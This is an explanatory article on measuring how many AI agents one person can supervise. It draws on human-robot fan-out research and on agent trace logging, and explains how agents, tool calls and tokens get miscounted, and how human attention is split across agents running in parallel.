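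- **Neglect time** (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the person ignores it.
- **Interaction time** (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

Neglect time depends on how much performance the user will accept. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005), 40 volunteers guided simulated robots through mazes while also doing other tasks. After 30 seconds without attention, robots that followed a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity, while robots that needed an instruction at every junction had almost stopped making progress. A user who accepts 40% can ignore the waypoint robots for half a minute, but one who insists on 80% has to come back sooner.

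A robot takes up the fraction IT/(IT + NT) of its user's time. Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working effectively, is the inverse of that fraction:

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a robot can run for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention. The formula gives a fan-out of 6. While one robot runs, the person can spend 10 minutes on each of five others before the first needs attention again.

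A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot might run for a long time on instructions written in formal logic, but writing them could take more time than the robot saves. They also note that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Run length has the same weakness, since a slow agent can have long runs without doing more work.

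### Why tests without users overstated neglect time

A robot can be running without being neglected. If its distance gauge is unreliable, the user may watch it all the way to its destination. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, therefore introduced activity time (AT), the time a robot makes effective progress after a command, until it stops or gets another one. Their equations are

AT = O × IT + NT

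FO = AT/IT

where FO is fan-out and O, the overlap, is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also active. Driving a car has an overlap close to 1 and almost no neglect time, so AT is about equal to IT and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup, so its overlap is 0, but it can then run for months.

Combining the two equations gives FO = NT/IT + O, which matches the earlier formula only when the overlap is 1. With an overlap of 0, the robots in the example have a fan-out of 5 instead of 6, because one of the person's six robots stands idle while it gets attention. Similarly, a finished coding agent usually does nothing while the user reads its result.

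Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without users. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the neglect times they saw in actual use. Videos showed that users often spotted a dead end and redirected the robot before it got there. Many users also didn't trust the robots with obstacles, so they set nearby goals they were sure the robot could reach. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much a robot's activity overlapped with the user's attention.

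Tests of AI agents working alone could mislead people in a similar way. An agent may be able to finish a five-hour task without help, but a user who doesn't trust it will give it smaller tasks and interrupt it sooner.

### The robot races

Olsen and Wood tested their equation with robots that searched a maze for hidden targets. All the robots had the same controls, but they differed in intelligence. The "simple" robots stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robots could get around some obstacles but became trapped in dead ends, and the "plan" robots planned a path through the area within sensor range. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of active robots.

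Some early participants collected their pay without trying hard, which kept fan-out low. The researchers then had people race in groups of eight for cash prizes, and got higher and more consistent results.

Interaction happens mostly in the user's head and couldn't be timed directly, so it was calculated by dividing activity time by fan-out. The result is called interaction effort. The controls were the same for every type of robot, so interaction effort should also be the same if the equation is right.

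| Share of maze blocked | Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Plan | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Fan-out varied about sixfold, but the differences in interaction effort were not statistically significant in either race.

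This supports the equation less than it seems to. The average number of active robots equals the rate at which the person gives commands, multiplied by how long each command keeps a robot active. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore gives the average time between commands. The races showed that people gave commands at about the same rate whichever robots they had. They didn't show that people spent all the time between commands on the robots, and any time a participant spent daydreaming would have counted as interaction effort.

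The equation also failed in two later races. In one, a smaller display forced people to scroll around the maze. Interaction effort rose by 25% for the bounce robots and 26% for the plan robots, as expected with a worse interface, but by 46% for the simple robots. Their fan-out was only 1.12, so people were more or less driving a single robot. In the other race, the researchers varied the robots' speed. From the slowest bounce robots to the fastest, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and interaction effort from 3.51 to 2.53, although the controls hadn't changed.

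Olsen and Wood explain these results by dividing interaction time into four parts:

1. checking on the robots and choosing which one to help;
2. remembering or working out what that robot was doing;
3. deciding what it should do next;
4. giving the command.

The first two parts of interaction time take longer when there are more robots. Interaction time therefore depends partly on fan-out, and a figure measured with one robot may be too low for ten.

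### Waiting for the person

Robots also have to wait when the person is busy or hasn't noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Wait time (WT) is the sum of the waits caused by queues and the waits caused by lost awareness. If neglect time is 50 minutes and interaction time is 10 minutes, adding a wait time of 10 minutes lowers fan-out from 6 to 3.5.

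To measure these waits, they asked 12 people to supervise four simulated military drones, with three people using each of four versions of the software. The drones flew themselves. The operators changed the drones' plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire. Each operator did one 30-minute session with 7 replanning events and another with 13.

Lost awareness caused a mean delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Cummings and Mitchell counted a delay as lost awareness when a drone needed help but the operator wasn't working on that or any other problem. In the busier session, adding the waits to the formula cut the calculated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

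The 36% fall was for software that used management by exception. It announced that a drone was about to arm or fire, and went ahead unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators had less to do, but drones still waited because operators failed to notice problems. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

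These capacities were calculated, and the experiment didn't test whether people would have done better with two drones or worse with six, since everyone had four throughout. Only three people used each version, so differences between the versions could also be partly due to who used them.

The revised formula may also overstate the effect of queues. Suppose six agents each run for an average of 50 minutes and then need an average of 10 minutes of attention. Together they need exactly all of the person's time. But if the times vary randomly with an exponential distribution, a common assumption in queueing theory, several agents will sometimes need attention at once. An agent then waits an average of about 14 minutes for attention, and about four of the six are running at any moment.

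With a 14-minute wait, the revised formula gives a capacity of about three. With three agents, only about 2.4 would be running on average, so the person gets more work done with six. The formula adds an agent's wait to its interaction time, as if the person spent those minutes on that agent. But when agents wait in a queue, the person spends those minutes on another agent, whose interaction time already includes them. Adding the wait makes more sense when it comes from lost awareness, because the person isn't helping any agent during that time.

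Even the original formula's limit of six agents leaves the person no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, four agents would keep the person busy 67% of the time and five would do so 83% of the time, so four may be a more sensible limit.

### Where performance levels off

The most direct way to find fan-out is to keep adding robots until the results stop improving. Crandall and Cummings did this in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), with 12 people and teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze, and any robot still inside at the end was lost.

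The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched more of them from deep inside the maze. They also lost more robots than the smaller teams did. Teams of four to six robots did best overall.

Neglect time changed a lot with team size. People with only a few robots had time to manage them closely and often changed a robot's route while it was still moving, but people with more robots left them alone for longer. Interaction time hardly changed, and was about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. But people got worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew.

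Crandall and Cummings then tested whether four published methods could predict the best team size from measurements with a single team size, and none was consistently right. Two of them, counting active robots and calculating NT/IT + 1, gave higher estimates when the measured team was larger. The third, which includes waiting time, gave steadier estimates, but they were too low, perhaps partly because of how the formula handles queues. The fourth, based on how well robots performed with and without attention, gave 3 for three of the measured team sizes and 5 for the other.

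This matters when estimating a user's fan-out from ordinary records of agent use. Someone with two agents may interrupt them often for lack of anything else to do, and the recorded neglect times would then be too short to show how many agents that person could manage.

### Attended time in place of hours worked

A simpler measure doesn't try to predict anyone's limit. It takes the agent-hours ratio from earlier and replaces hours worked with attended time, which covers only the time the person spends reading, deciding or typing about the agents' work:

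agent-hours per attended hour = total agent-hours ÷ attended hours

In the worked example, the agents ran for 2.5 agent-hours in one clock hour. The person spent 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, reading session B's result, so the agents ran for 12.5 agent-hours per hour of the person's attention. Without the subagents, the figure is 7.5.

This doesn't mean the person could run 12 agents at once. Session B ran for 30 minutes and then needed 12 minutes of attention. By the formula NT/IT + 1, one person could manage about 3.5 sessions like it, with 2.5 running at any moment. The higher ratio comes mostly from session A and its subagents, which got no attention during the hour.

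The jobs will need some attention later. If typing the two requests took 3 minutes before the hour began, and reading A's result takes 15 minutes after it ends, the attended time for both jobs is 30 minutes and the ratio drops to 5. Attended time is therefore more informative when it covers whole jobs instead of a fixed hour.

Hours worked and attended hours can differ widely in a company too. OpenAI's August ratio was 3.1 agent-hours per hour worked. The number of agent-hours per attended hour would also be 3.1 if its researchers spent all their working time supervising agents, but it would be 12.4 if they spent a quarter of it doing so.

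### Newer work on AI agents

Several papers from 2026 apply parts of this research to AI agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) came closest to a fan-out experiment in *ParallelPilot*. They built a tool that helps developers plan parallel coding sessions, keeps a record of them and shows which ones need attention. Sixteen developers used coding agents for 20 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes without it, on similar sets of six small tasks.

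The average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. As in the robot race with the small display, a change in the interface affected how many agents people could manage. But the developers didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They also didn't have to review the code, which can take up much of the interaction time in real work.

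People lose awareness of coding agents too. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers before building the tool, and some described finding an agent that had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen.

However, an agent that has asked a question doesn't always have to stop. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. While an agent waits, it can do other parts of its task or look for the answer on its own, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. Waiting can therefore do much less harm than in the drone experiment.

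An agent that looks for an answer itself saves the person's attention, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the agent's files, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. After one failure the chance is about 17%, and after two it is 10%. At some point the agent should ask the person.

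Wang and colleagues prove that looking at each agent separately can't give the best policy, because each question may delay the answers to others. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. They measured its performance with a penalty that included delays, searches and the person's time. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average penalty was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right, so it leaves out the effect of hurried decisions.

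*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses queueing theory to estimate how long requests for human review will wait. By its formula, if a reviewer can handle six requests an hour and receives three, each request waits an average of 10 minutes. At five requests an hour, the average wait rises to 50 minutes. If nobody can review a request in time, *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action. If the action went ahead instead, the busiest reviewers would prevent the fewest mistakes.

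Other work looks for a ratio with human effort in the denominator. *Leverage Laws* (2026) proposes one for each task, based partly on the effort supervision takes. It also accounts for how instructions can be shorter when the person and the agent already share context. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on an AI project of that name, tracks agent actions per human prompt among 22 participants. Prompts are easy to count, but one might take five seconds to write and another might follow half an hour of reading. *Atria Dawn* cautions that a rising ratio doesn't show what the delegated work is worth or who remains responsible for it.

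### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Attention is much harder to record than running time. If session B stops at minute 30 and the person replies at minute 42, the log can't show whether they read for all 12 minutes or read for two and did something else for the rest. They might also think about the problem on the way home, which leaves no record. METR has a rule for estimating attended time, but any such rule relies on assumptions about these gaps.

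Short waits make it harder to tell whether a person is free. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how people waiting for an agent tend either to switch to something else, which can fragment their attention, or to watch the agent and wonder whether they are wasting time. If an agent stops after 45 seconds, about the median turn length in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the person may have been free in principle but unable to do much with the time. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring free time by giving people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and checking how much they complete. That works in a laboratory, but it would be hard to ask of people doing their normal jobs.

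It is also harder to tell when an agent's neglect time has ended. In the robot races, a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal. A coding agent can keep editing files and running tests for an hour after it has misunderstood the task, and its log may look much like that of an agent doing well. Its neglect time ended when it misunderstood the task, even though it stayed active.

The basic formula assumes that all the robots are alike and work independently, whereas one person's agents may be doing very different tasks. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Suppose one agent can run for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, while another can run for only 5 minutes and needs 2. Together they take up only about 45% of the person's time, but the second agent will still run out of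 useful work and wait while the person attends to the first.

A high ratio of agent-hours to attended hours can also be a sign of carelessness. If the person had skimmed session B's result in 3 minutes instead of reading it for 12, the ratio would have risen from 12.5 to 50. If a script starts an agent every night and nobody reads its work, the attended time is zero and the ratio is infinite. The robot researchers avoided this problem by requiring robots to perform acceptably, and a ratio for software agents needs a similar check on the quality of the work.

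The robot model fits subagents worst. They usually interact only with the orchestrator, so the person's interaction time with them is zero, and dividing by zero gives an infinite fan-out. Treating session A and its subagents as a single unit avoids this, but it counts only two agents in the example, even though up to five were running. Counting every subagent makes the ratio rise with the number of subagents, even if the person does nothing differently. If session A's agent had started eight subagents instead of four, the total would have been 230 agent-minutes, and the ratio would have risen from 12.5 to about 19.

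## Which agents and tool calls to count, and how work gets counted twice

Every measure of autonomy described so far starts from a log of what the agents did. Whoever reads the log has to decide which records represent agents, which represent actions, and which repeat what another record already covers. Depending on these choices, the tool call count for the same hour of work in the worked example can be anywhere from 34 to 154.

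### How logs represent agents

Logs of AI agents use a method that engineers developed to follow a single request through many programs. Each step gets a timed record, called a span, which links to the span of the step that started it. The linked spans form a tree, called a trace. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, defines the format, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends it to AI agents. An `invoke_agent` span covers a run of an agent, and an `execute_tool` span covers a tool call. These conventions are still in development, so the names may change.

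Claude Code can export its activity in the same format, with field names of its own. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists them:

| What the field identifies | OpenTelemetry conventions | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `session.id` |
| The prompt that set off the work | – | `prompt.id` |
| The agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` | `agent_id` |
| The agent that started it | link to the parent span | `parent_agent_id` |
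| The tool call | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `tool_use_id` |

In the worked example, session A's tree has the person's prompt at the top and the agent's 14 tool calls below it. Each subagent's 15 calls are below the call that started that subagent. Session B is a separate tree with a single layer of 20 calls.

The number of agents in this log is the number of sessions plus the number of distinct agent IDs, which gives six. Claude Code leaves out `agent_id` for the main agent of a session, so counting distinct IDs alone would include the four subagents but miss the main agents in sessions A and B. It also leaves out `parent_agent_id` for subagents that the main agent starts directly. All four subagents in this hour were started that way, so a search for records with that field would return none of them.

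Even the number of sessions can be too high. Claude Code's session counter goes up by one when a user opens agent view, the screen that lists their sessions, although the screen isn't an agent. Anthropic marks these entries so that users can filter them out.

Counting agents by OpenTelemetry's agent ID can cause a different kind of undercount. The example ID in the conventions looks like that of an assistant that a developer sets up once and can run many times. Four subagents from one such setup could share an ID and be counted as one.

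### Orchestrators that wait

An agent's span stays open while it waits for its subagents. Adding up the spans in the worked example gives 60 minutes for session A's agent, 80 for the subagents and 30 for session B's agent. The total is 170 agent-minutes instead of 150 because it includes the 20 minutes when A's agent was only waiting.

In a real example from OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide for developers who run agents on its platform, a main agent started two subagents in a turn that lasted 97 seconds. The subagents ran for 24 and 21 seconds, and the main agent's span covered the full 97. The three spans add up to 142 seconds, but the main agent may have spent part of its 97 seconds waiting.

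Monitoring software for ordinary programs avoids this double counting by calculating self-time, a span's duration minus the time its children cover, as the developer Vladimir explains in *When agent trace metrics lie*. Session A's agent has a self-time of 60 − 20 = 40 minutes, which brings the total back to 150 minutes.

The amount to subtract is the clock time during which any child is running, which is 20 minutes here. Subtracting the sum of the children's durations would give A's agent 60 − 80 = −20 minutes and lower the hour's total to 90.

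Self-time also assumes that the parent was idle while its children ran. In OpenAI's example, the main agent made a tool call while the subagents were working, so subtracting all of their time would remove some of the main agent's work. If session A's agent had started its subagents in the background and kept working from minute 10 to minute 30, 170 agent-minutes would be the right answer.

It is therefore better to subtract the waits that the log records. OpenAI's traces include a separate span each time an agent waits for others, and the recorded turn had three. Claude Code records whether each subagent ran in the background. That helps, but it doesn't establish what the orchestrator did in the meantime, so someone still has to check whether the orchestrator made model requests or tool calls while the subagent ran.

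Agents also wait for people. Claude Code records the wait for permission as its own span, but it has two fields named `duration_ms` that treat the wait differently. The field on a tool call's span includes the wait, while the field on the event that records the call's result covers only the execution. If a person takes 15 minutes to approve a test that runs for one minute, the span's duration is 16 minutes and the event's is one minute.

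Elapsed time needs none of these corrections. Vladimir's rule subtracts the earliest start time in a trace from the latest end time, even when branches run in parallel. This works for a single turn, but over a whole session it would also count the hours between turns when no agent was running.

### Which tool calls to count

Tool calls need no such subtraction, and anyone can count them without knowing how a system divides its work among agents. But the total still depends on which calls are included:

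| What the count includes | A's agent | A's subagents | B's agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sessions that the person started | 14 | – | 20 | 34 |
| Only calls that do the work | 10 | 60 | 20 | 90 |
| Those calls and the ones that start subagents | 14 | 60 | 20 | 94 |
| Rolled-up totals for parents, plus the subagents' records | 74 | 60 | 20 | 154 |

The figure of 34 is the least useful because delegation lowers it. If session A's agent had made the subagents' 60 calls itself, the count would have been 90.

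The best count for the amount of work is 90, since it stays the same whether one agent makes the calls or several do. The count of 94 includes four calls that only started agents. The difference is small here, but coordination can take up most of the calls in a short task. Of the ten tool calls in OpenAI's recorded turn, two started subagents, three waited for them and one sent input to an agent. The other four ran a command, fetched documents or used another outside tool. An orchestrator that checked on its subagents more often would raise the total without getting more done.

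Calls that start subagents still matter for supervision, because each one leads to further actions based on instructions that a model wrote. It makes sense to report them separately, as 90 calls that did the work and 4 that started subagents.

Filtering by tool name separates them automatically in both Claude Code's and OpenAI's traces, but filtering by position in the tree is less reliable. Vladimir suggests counting only the spans with no children, because the others are often just wrappers. In Claude Code, a subagent's calls hang from the call that started it, so leaving out every call with other calls beneath it gives 90. In OpenAI's traces, a subagent hangs from its parent agent, and the call that started it is a separate branch with nothing beneath it. For a tree of that shape, the same rule would also count the starting call and give 94.

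Counting spans instead of calls would overcount tool calls in Claude Code, because each call has one span for the whole call, one for the permission decision and one for the execution. The 94 calls in the example could therefore produce 282 spans.

Some tool calls never run because a person or a rule refuses them. Claude Code logs a decision event for both accepted and rejected calls, but a result event only for calls that ran. Decision events are therefore better for counting the calls agents attempted, and result events for counting the calls that ran.

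None of these counts reflects the size of an action. One call might read a single line of a file, while another runs a script that changes thousands of files.

### Totals that already include the subagents

The highest figure, 154, counts the subagents' work twice. This can happen with Claude Code, which records every tool call individually and then, when a subagent finishes, writes another event with the total number of calls that subagent made. In the worked example, the individual records add up to 94. The four closing events report 15 calls each, and adding those 60 to the 94 gives 154.

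More layers can make this worse. If each subagent had passed its 15 calls on to a subagent of its own, and every agent's record included the totals of the agents below it, the same 60 calls would appear in the records of three layers.

Token counts are prone to the same error, which has affected several tools. Vladimir noticed it while building software to compare traces, when the token counts were twice as high as expected. In an example from the same article, three model requests together use 2,300 tokens. If the agent's span also records that total, adding up all the spans gives 4,600.

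Vladimir also describes a case involving Microsoft's Agent Framework and Langfuse, a monitoring platform. The framework put the model's name on the span for the whole agent run. Langfuse treated any span with a model name as a model request and estimated its tokens, so it counted both the run and the requests inside it. *Nested LLM call counting discrepancy*, from Braintrust, reports a similar fault in Braintrust's own monitoring product. With one popular programming library, the product labelled three layers of wrapping around a request as model requests too, so one request appeared as four.

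OpenTelemetry's conventions don't prevent this. They recommend putting token counts on the span for an agent's run but, as Vladimir points out, don't specify whether those counts include the agent's descendants. A reader may not be able to tell from the numbers alone, either. If a parent's span has a cost of $0.05 and its two children cost $0.02 and $0.03, the parent's figure could be the children's total, or the parent could have spent another $0.05 itself.

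Analysts can avoid double counting by taking the total at the top of the tree or by adding up records that each cover only one agent's own work. Pydantic, which develops a library for building agents, deliberately separates the two. A session's usage total includes the runs it delegates, but the session's span excludes them, so developers can add up the spans without counting work twice.

This choice has to be made separately for each field. On OpenAI's agent spans, the duration includes subagents, but the token count excludes them. In the recorded turn, the three agents used 127,957, 34,540 and 89,971 tokens, which add up to the session's total of 252,468. Taking the main agent's count as the total would have missed about half the tokens. In Claude Code's closing event for a subagent, the tool-call count covers the whole run, but the token count covers only the last model request. A short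 test with a known answer is a good way to check what a field covers.

### Copies of the same record

A log can also contain the same work twice without any parent totals. This happened with ccusage, which adds up coding agents' token use. When a Codex user forks a session, the new session starts with the history of the first. A bug report by astarforbae in *@ccusage/codex* gives the example of a session that used 100 tokens and a fork that brought the total to 150. The tool added 100 and 150 and reported 250.

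Claude can also produce several messages in one step, for example when it calls several tools at once. According to Anthropic, those messages share an ID, and each repeats the token usage for the whole step. When session A's agent starts its four subagents, the log could contain four messages with the same usage figure. If the step used 50,000 tokens, adding the four figures would give 200,000.

Unique identifiers prevent double counting if the copies keep the original's ID. Counting tokens once per message ID gives the right total. Claude Code also puts a call's `tool_use_id` on its span, decision event and result event, so the example has 94 distinct IDs however many records contain them. For forked sessions, astarforbae tried removing duplicates by comparing the content of the token records.

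### Subagents missing from the record

Many tools make the opposite error and leave subagents out. Claude Code stores each subagent's steps in a separate file, in a folder beside the main session's file. Pearce explains in *Inside the subagent trace file* that the main file doesn't record the subagent's individual steps. A script that reads only the main files would find 34 tool calls in the worked example.

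Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* drew on about 19 million rows of Claude Code activity over 30 days and found that 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once. But the researchers counted each session as one agent and could not see the subagents inside it. They would put the person in the worked example among the 84%, with a peak of two, even though five agents ran at once for 20 minutes.

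Some tools include subagents' usage but don't show it separately. In the forum post *Subagents blur the statistics on the dashboard*, Artemonim complains that the dashboard for Cursor, another coding agent, merges subagents' usage with the main agent's. The total may be right, but a user who pairs an expensive model with a cheap one can't see how much work each did. Developers who run Cursor's agents from their own programs have also had trouble. A reply in *In SDK, sub agent token calculation*, a thread on the same forum, suggests downloading a user's usage records with the team's access key and picking out those with the right conversation ID.

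An agent can also start another agent with an ordinary shell command. Claude Code doesn't pass its export settings to programs it runs this way, so the new agent may send no records unless someone has configured it separately. The parent's log would show one shell command, however long the new agent worked.

Records can go missing for more mundane reasons. Anthropic notes that if Claude Code can't reach the server that collects its records, it drops them by default without showing an error, and the agent carries on. OpenAI builds a trace only after the turn has ended, so an export leaves out any turn still in progress. Long turns are more likely than short ones to be in progress during an export, so exporting the data too early will tend to leave out the runs that matter most for measuring autonomy.

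### Requests that can't be linked

When a company supplies a model for other companies' agents, the customer's software runs the loop and sends each step to the model as a separate request. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably tell which of these requests belong to the same session, so it can't work out how long its customers' agents ran or how many ran at once.

For its study of autonomy, Anthropic instead took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from these customers. Analysing agents' behaviour one tool call at a time makes very different agents comparable, but Anthropic acknowledges that it gives long runs more weight.

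The worked example shows how much this can matter. Session A and its subagents made 74 of the 94 calls. A randomly chosen call therefore has a 79% chance of coming from session A, although it was only one of two jobs. The average job had 47 calls, but the job behind a randomly chosen call had an average of

(74² + 20²) ÷ 94 ≈ 62.5 calls

Dividing each call's weight by the number of calls in its job would correct this, but the information about which calls belong to the same job is missing.

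The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that 73% of tool calls in its sample appeared to involve a human in some way. The share of agents' runs that involved a human could differ. If the person in the worked example had watched all of session B and none of session A, they would have supervised half of the jobs but only 21% of the calls. Anthropic also found less human involvement in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%). Complex tasks probably take more calls, so the share of runs with some human involvement may well be higher than the share of calls.

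Anthropic calls on the industry to develop ways to link requests while protecting customers' privacy. Some of the technology already exists. When a user turns on tracing in Claude Code and connects directly to Anthropic, each model request carries an identifier for its place in the trace. Other companies' agents could send a similar identifier, but only if their developers chose to.

### "User" messages that no person wrote

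Measures of run length and attention also depend on knowing when a person stepped in, and in most logs the only sign of this is a message labeled "user". But an orchestrator's messages can also have that label when it gives another agent a task or sends it a follow-up.

Suppose another agent is managing session A for the person and sends it a message at minute 30. If the log labels this as a user message, the hour becomes two 30-minute turns, and the longest measured unsupervised run falls from 60 minutes to 30, although no person was involved. An estimate of attended time based on user messages would also count attention that nobody gave. An automatic prompt every 10 minutes would keep the measured run length at 10 minutes or less, even if the person was away all week.

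METR faced this problem when it used typed messages to estimate how long people had worked in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It warns that when an agent starts new sessions, the messages the agent writes may look just like a person's. METR checked 100 randomly chosen "human-typed" messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. This supports its estimate of working time, but the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even a low rate could distort figures for the longest runs if the errors are concentrated in the most automated sessions.

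Software can send a message that a person wrote. The same METR employee, for example, sometimes used a loop that sent an agent the same file of instructions repeatedly until it had finished. A person may have written those instructions, but unsupervised time should be measured by whether a person was there when each message went out.

An agent may also receive text from people who aren't directing it, such as the comments it moderates for a company. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a human was involved in each tool call. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits.

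Logs contain some clues about where a message came from. In OpenAI's traces, a message from another agent should have a matching call that started the recipient or sent it input. Claude Code can record whether a session began in a terminal, in a code editor or through another program. It can also record whether a traced program passed on a link to its own trace. Interactive sessions ignore these links, however, so an interactive session opened by an agent can look like one opened by a person.

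Keyboard activity may be a better sign of human involvement than message labels. Claude Code times it separately from the agent's activity, and Jellyfish Research uses this timing to define an "autonomous streak", a series of minutes in one session without user action. A message that arrives without keyboard activity wouldn't break the streak, but a person who reads the agent's output for ten minutes without typing might not break it either.

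### What to report with each figure

Anyone who publishes a count of agents' activity should state four things:

- **The unit.** Is it sessions, agents, agent-hours or tool calls? If it is tool calls, do they include rejected calls and calls that only coordinate other agents?
- **The level of the tree.** Does the figure include subagents, and does each record cover one agent's own work or everything below it?
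- **The treatment of waiting.** Does running time include waits for subagents, for tools and for people?
- **The source of each "user" message.** Did a person send it, or did an agent or a script, and how did the researchers tell?

A complete statement for the worked example would be: "Six agents ran for 150 agent-minutes, excluding 20 minutes that one agent spent waiting for its subagents. They made 90 tool calls that did the work and 4 that started subagents, counting each agent's own calls once. The longest run without a message from a person was 60 minutes. No agent or script sent messages labelled as the user's in either main session."

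## Whether running more agents leaves less attention for each

Arithmetic settles part of this. If a person attends to one thing at a time, their agents can't get more attention in total than the hours the person works. The average attention per agent-hour therefore has a ceiling:

average attention per agent-hour ≤ human hours worked ÷ agent-hours

OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per workday means that a person can give at most about 19 minutes of attention to each hour that an agent runs. The limit is much lower for the heaviest users. OpenAI reports that users at the 99th percentile regularly passed 60 agent-hours a day. Someone whose agents run for a combined 71 hours in a day can give each agent-hour less than 7 minutes in an eight-hour working day.

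Actual attention is lower by an unknown amount, because people also do work that has nothing to do with their agents.

Even with the ceiling, a person can add agents without giving each one less attention, as long as they can take the time from other work. Suppose someone runs one agent through an eight-hour day and gives it 6 minutes of attention an hour, or 48 minutes in total. They can give a second agent the same attention by spending 48 minutes less on other work, and so on until ten agents fill the day. An eleventh would force the average down. With ten or fewer, whether the average falls depends on how people choose to spend their time.

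An average also doesn't show how attention is divided among sessions. In the worked example, 12 minutes of attention over 2.5 agent-hours averages 4.8 minutes per agent-hour. But session B got all 12 minutes, or 24 minutes per agent-hour, while session A and its subagents ran for two agent-hours with none.

Some attention also benefits many agents at once. If a person spends 10 minutes correcting a plan that 20 subagents will follow, the formula gives 30 seconds per subagent, but all 20 work from a plan that got the full 10 minutes. Any mistake the person misses also reaches all 20. People who worry about parallel agents think the same amount of oversight is being spread over more work. Others think people are moving their attention to plans, exceptions and results, where a minute affects more of the work than a minute spent watching one agent.

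### How often sessions overlap

Most people who use coding agents run far fewer at once than the ceiling, at least if subagents aren't counted. In Jellyfish Research's Claude Code records, 84% of users never ran more than two sessions at once, and 4.7% ever reached four. Several sessions were running in 6.1% of the more than 7 million active minutes. Even users who had reached four or more sessions spent over 80% of their active time with just one.

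Jellyfish offers two hypotheses. People may be unable to keep up with more than about two agents, or some agents may run in the background and need little watching. Later in the same article, however, it calls human attention "the binding constraint", which its data don't establish.

The explanation that agents work unattended in the background doesn't fit the main finding well. A user can work with one agent while another runs unattended, so a lot of unattended work should produce a lot of overlap. Background work could explain the few minutes in which several sessions ran, but not the many in which only one did. The exception is work that people hand to subagents, which wouldn't show up as overlap because Jellyfish couldn't see it.

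An attention limit fits better, but the same pattern can arise without one. Suppose a person has two sessions open, and each is active a fifth of the time, independently of the other. Both will be active 4% of the time and at least one will be active 36% of the time, so 89% of the time with any activity will have only one active session. Little overlap therefore mainly shows that sessions are often idle. They may be idle because the person's attention is on another session, or because the person is in a meeting or has no other task to hand over.

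Jellyfish's records separate user actions from agent activity, so they could help distinguish these cases. Attention is probably the limit if one session usually sits idle while its user is typing in another, but probably not if the user is inactive in every session. Jellyfish doesn't report this comparison.

It does report that heavy parallel users leave their agents alone more. On its measure of autonomy, users who peaked at four or more sessions had a median of 47.5%, compared with 0% for those who never ran two at once. But the median user in the single-session group was active for only 0.7 hours in the 30 days, compared with 32.5 hours in the group that peaked at four or more. Someone with so little use has had little chance to run four sessions at once or to trust one to work alone. Comparing people with similar hours of use would give better evidence about parallel work.

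### Approvals, interruptions and interventions

Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that experienced users more often let the agent act without asking first (full auto-approval), but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

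Anthropic's interpretation is that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This supports the view that people redirect their attention instead of withdrawing it. But interruptions per turn are a weak measure of attention because turns vary in length. For example, if new users interrupt 5% of 45-second turns, they step in 4 times per agent-hour. If experienced users interrupt 9% of 90-second turns, they step in 3.6 times.

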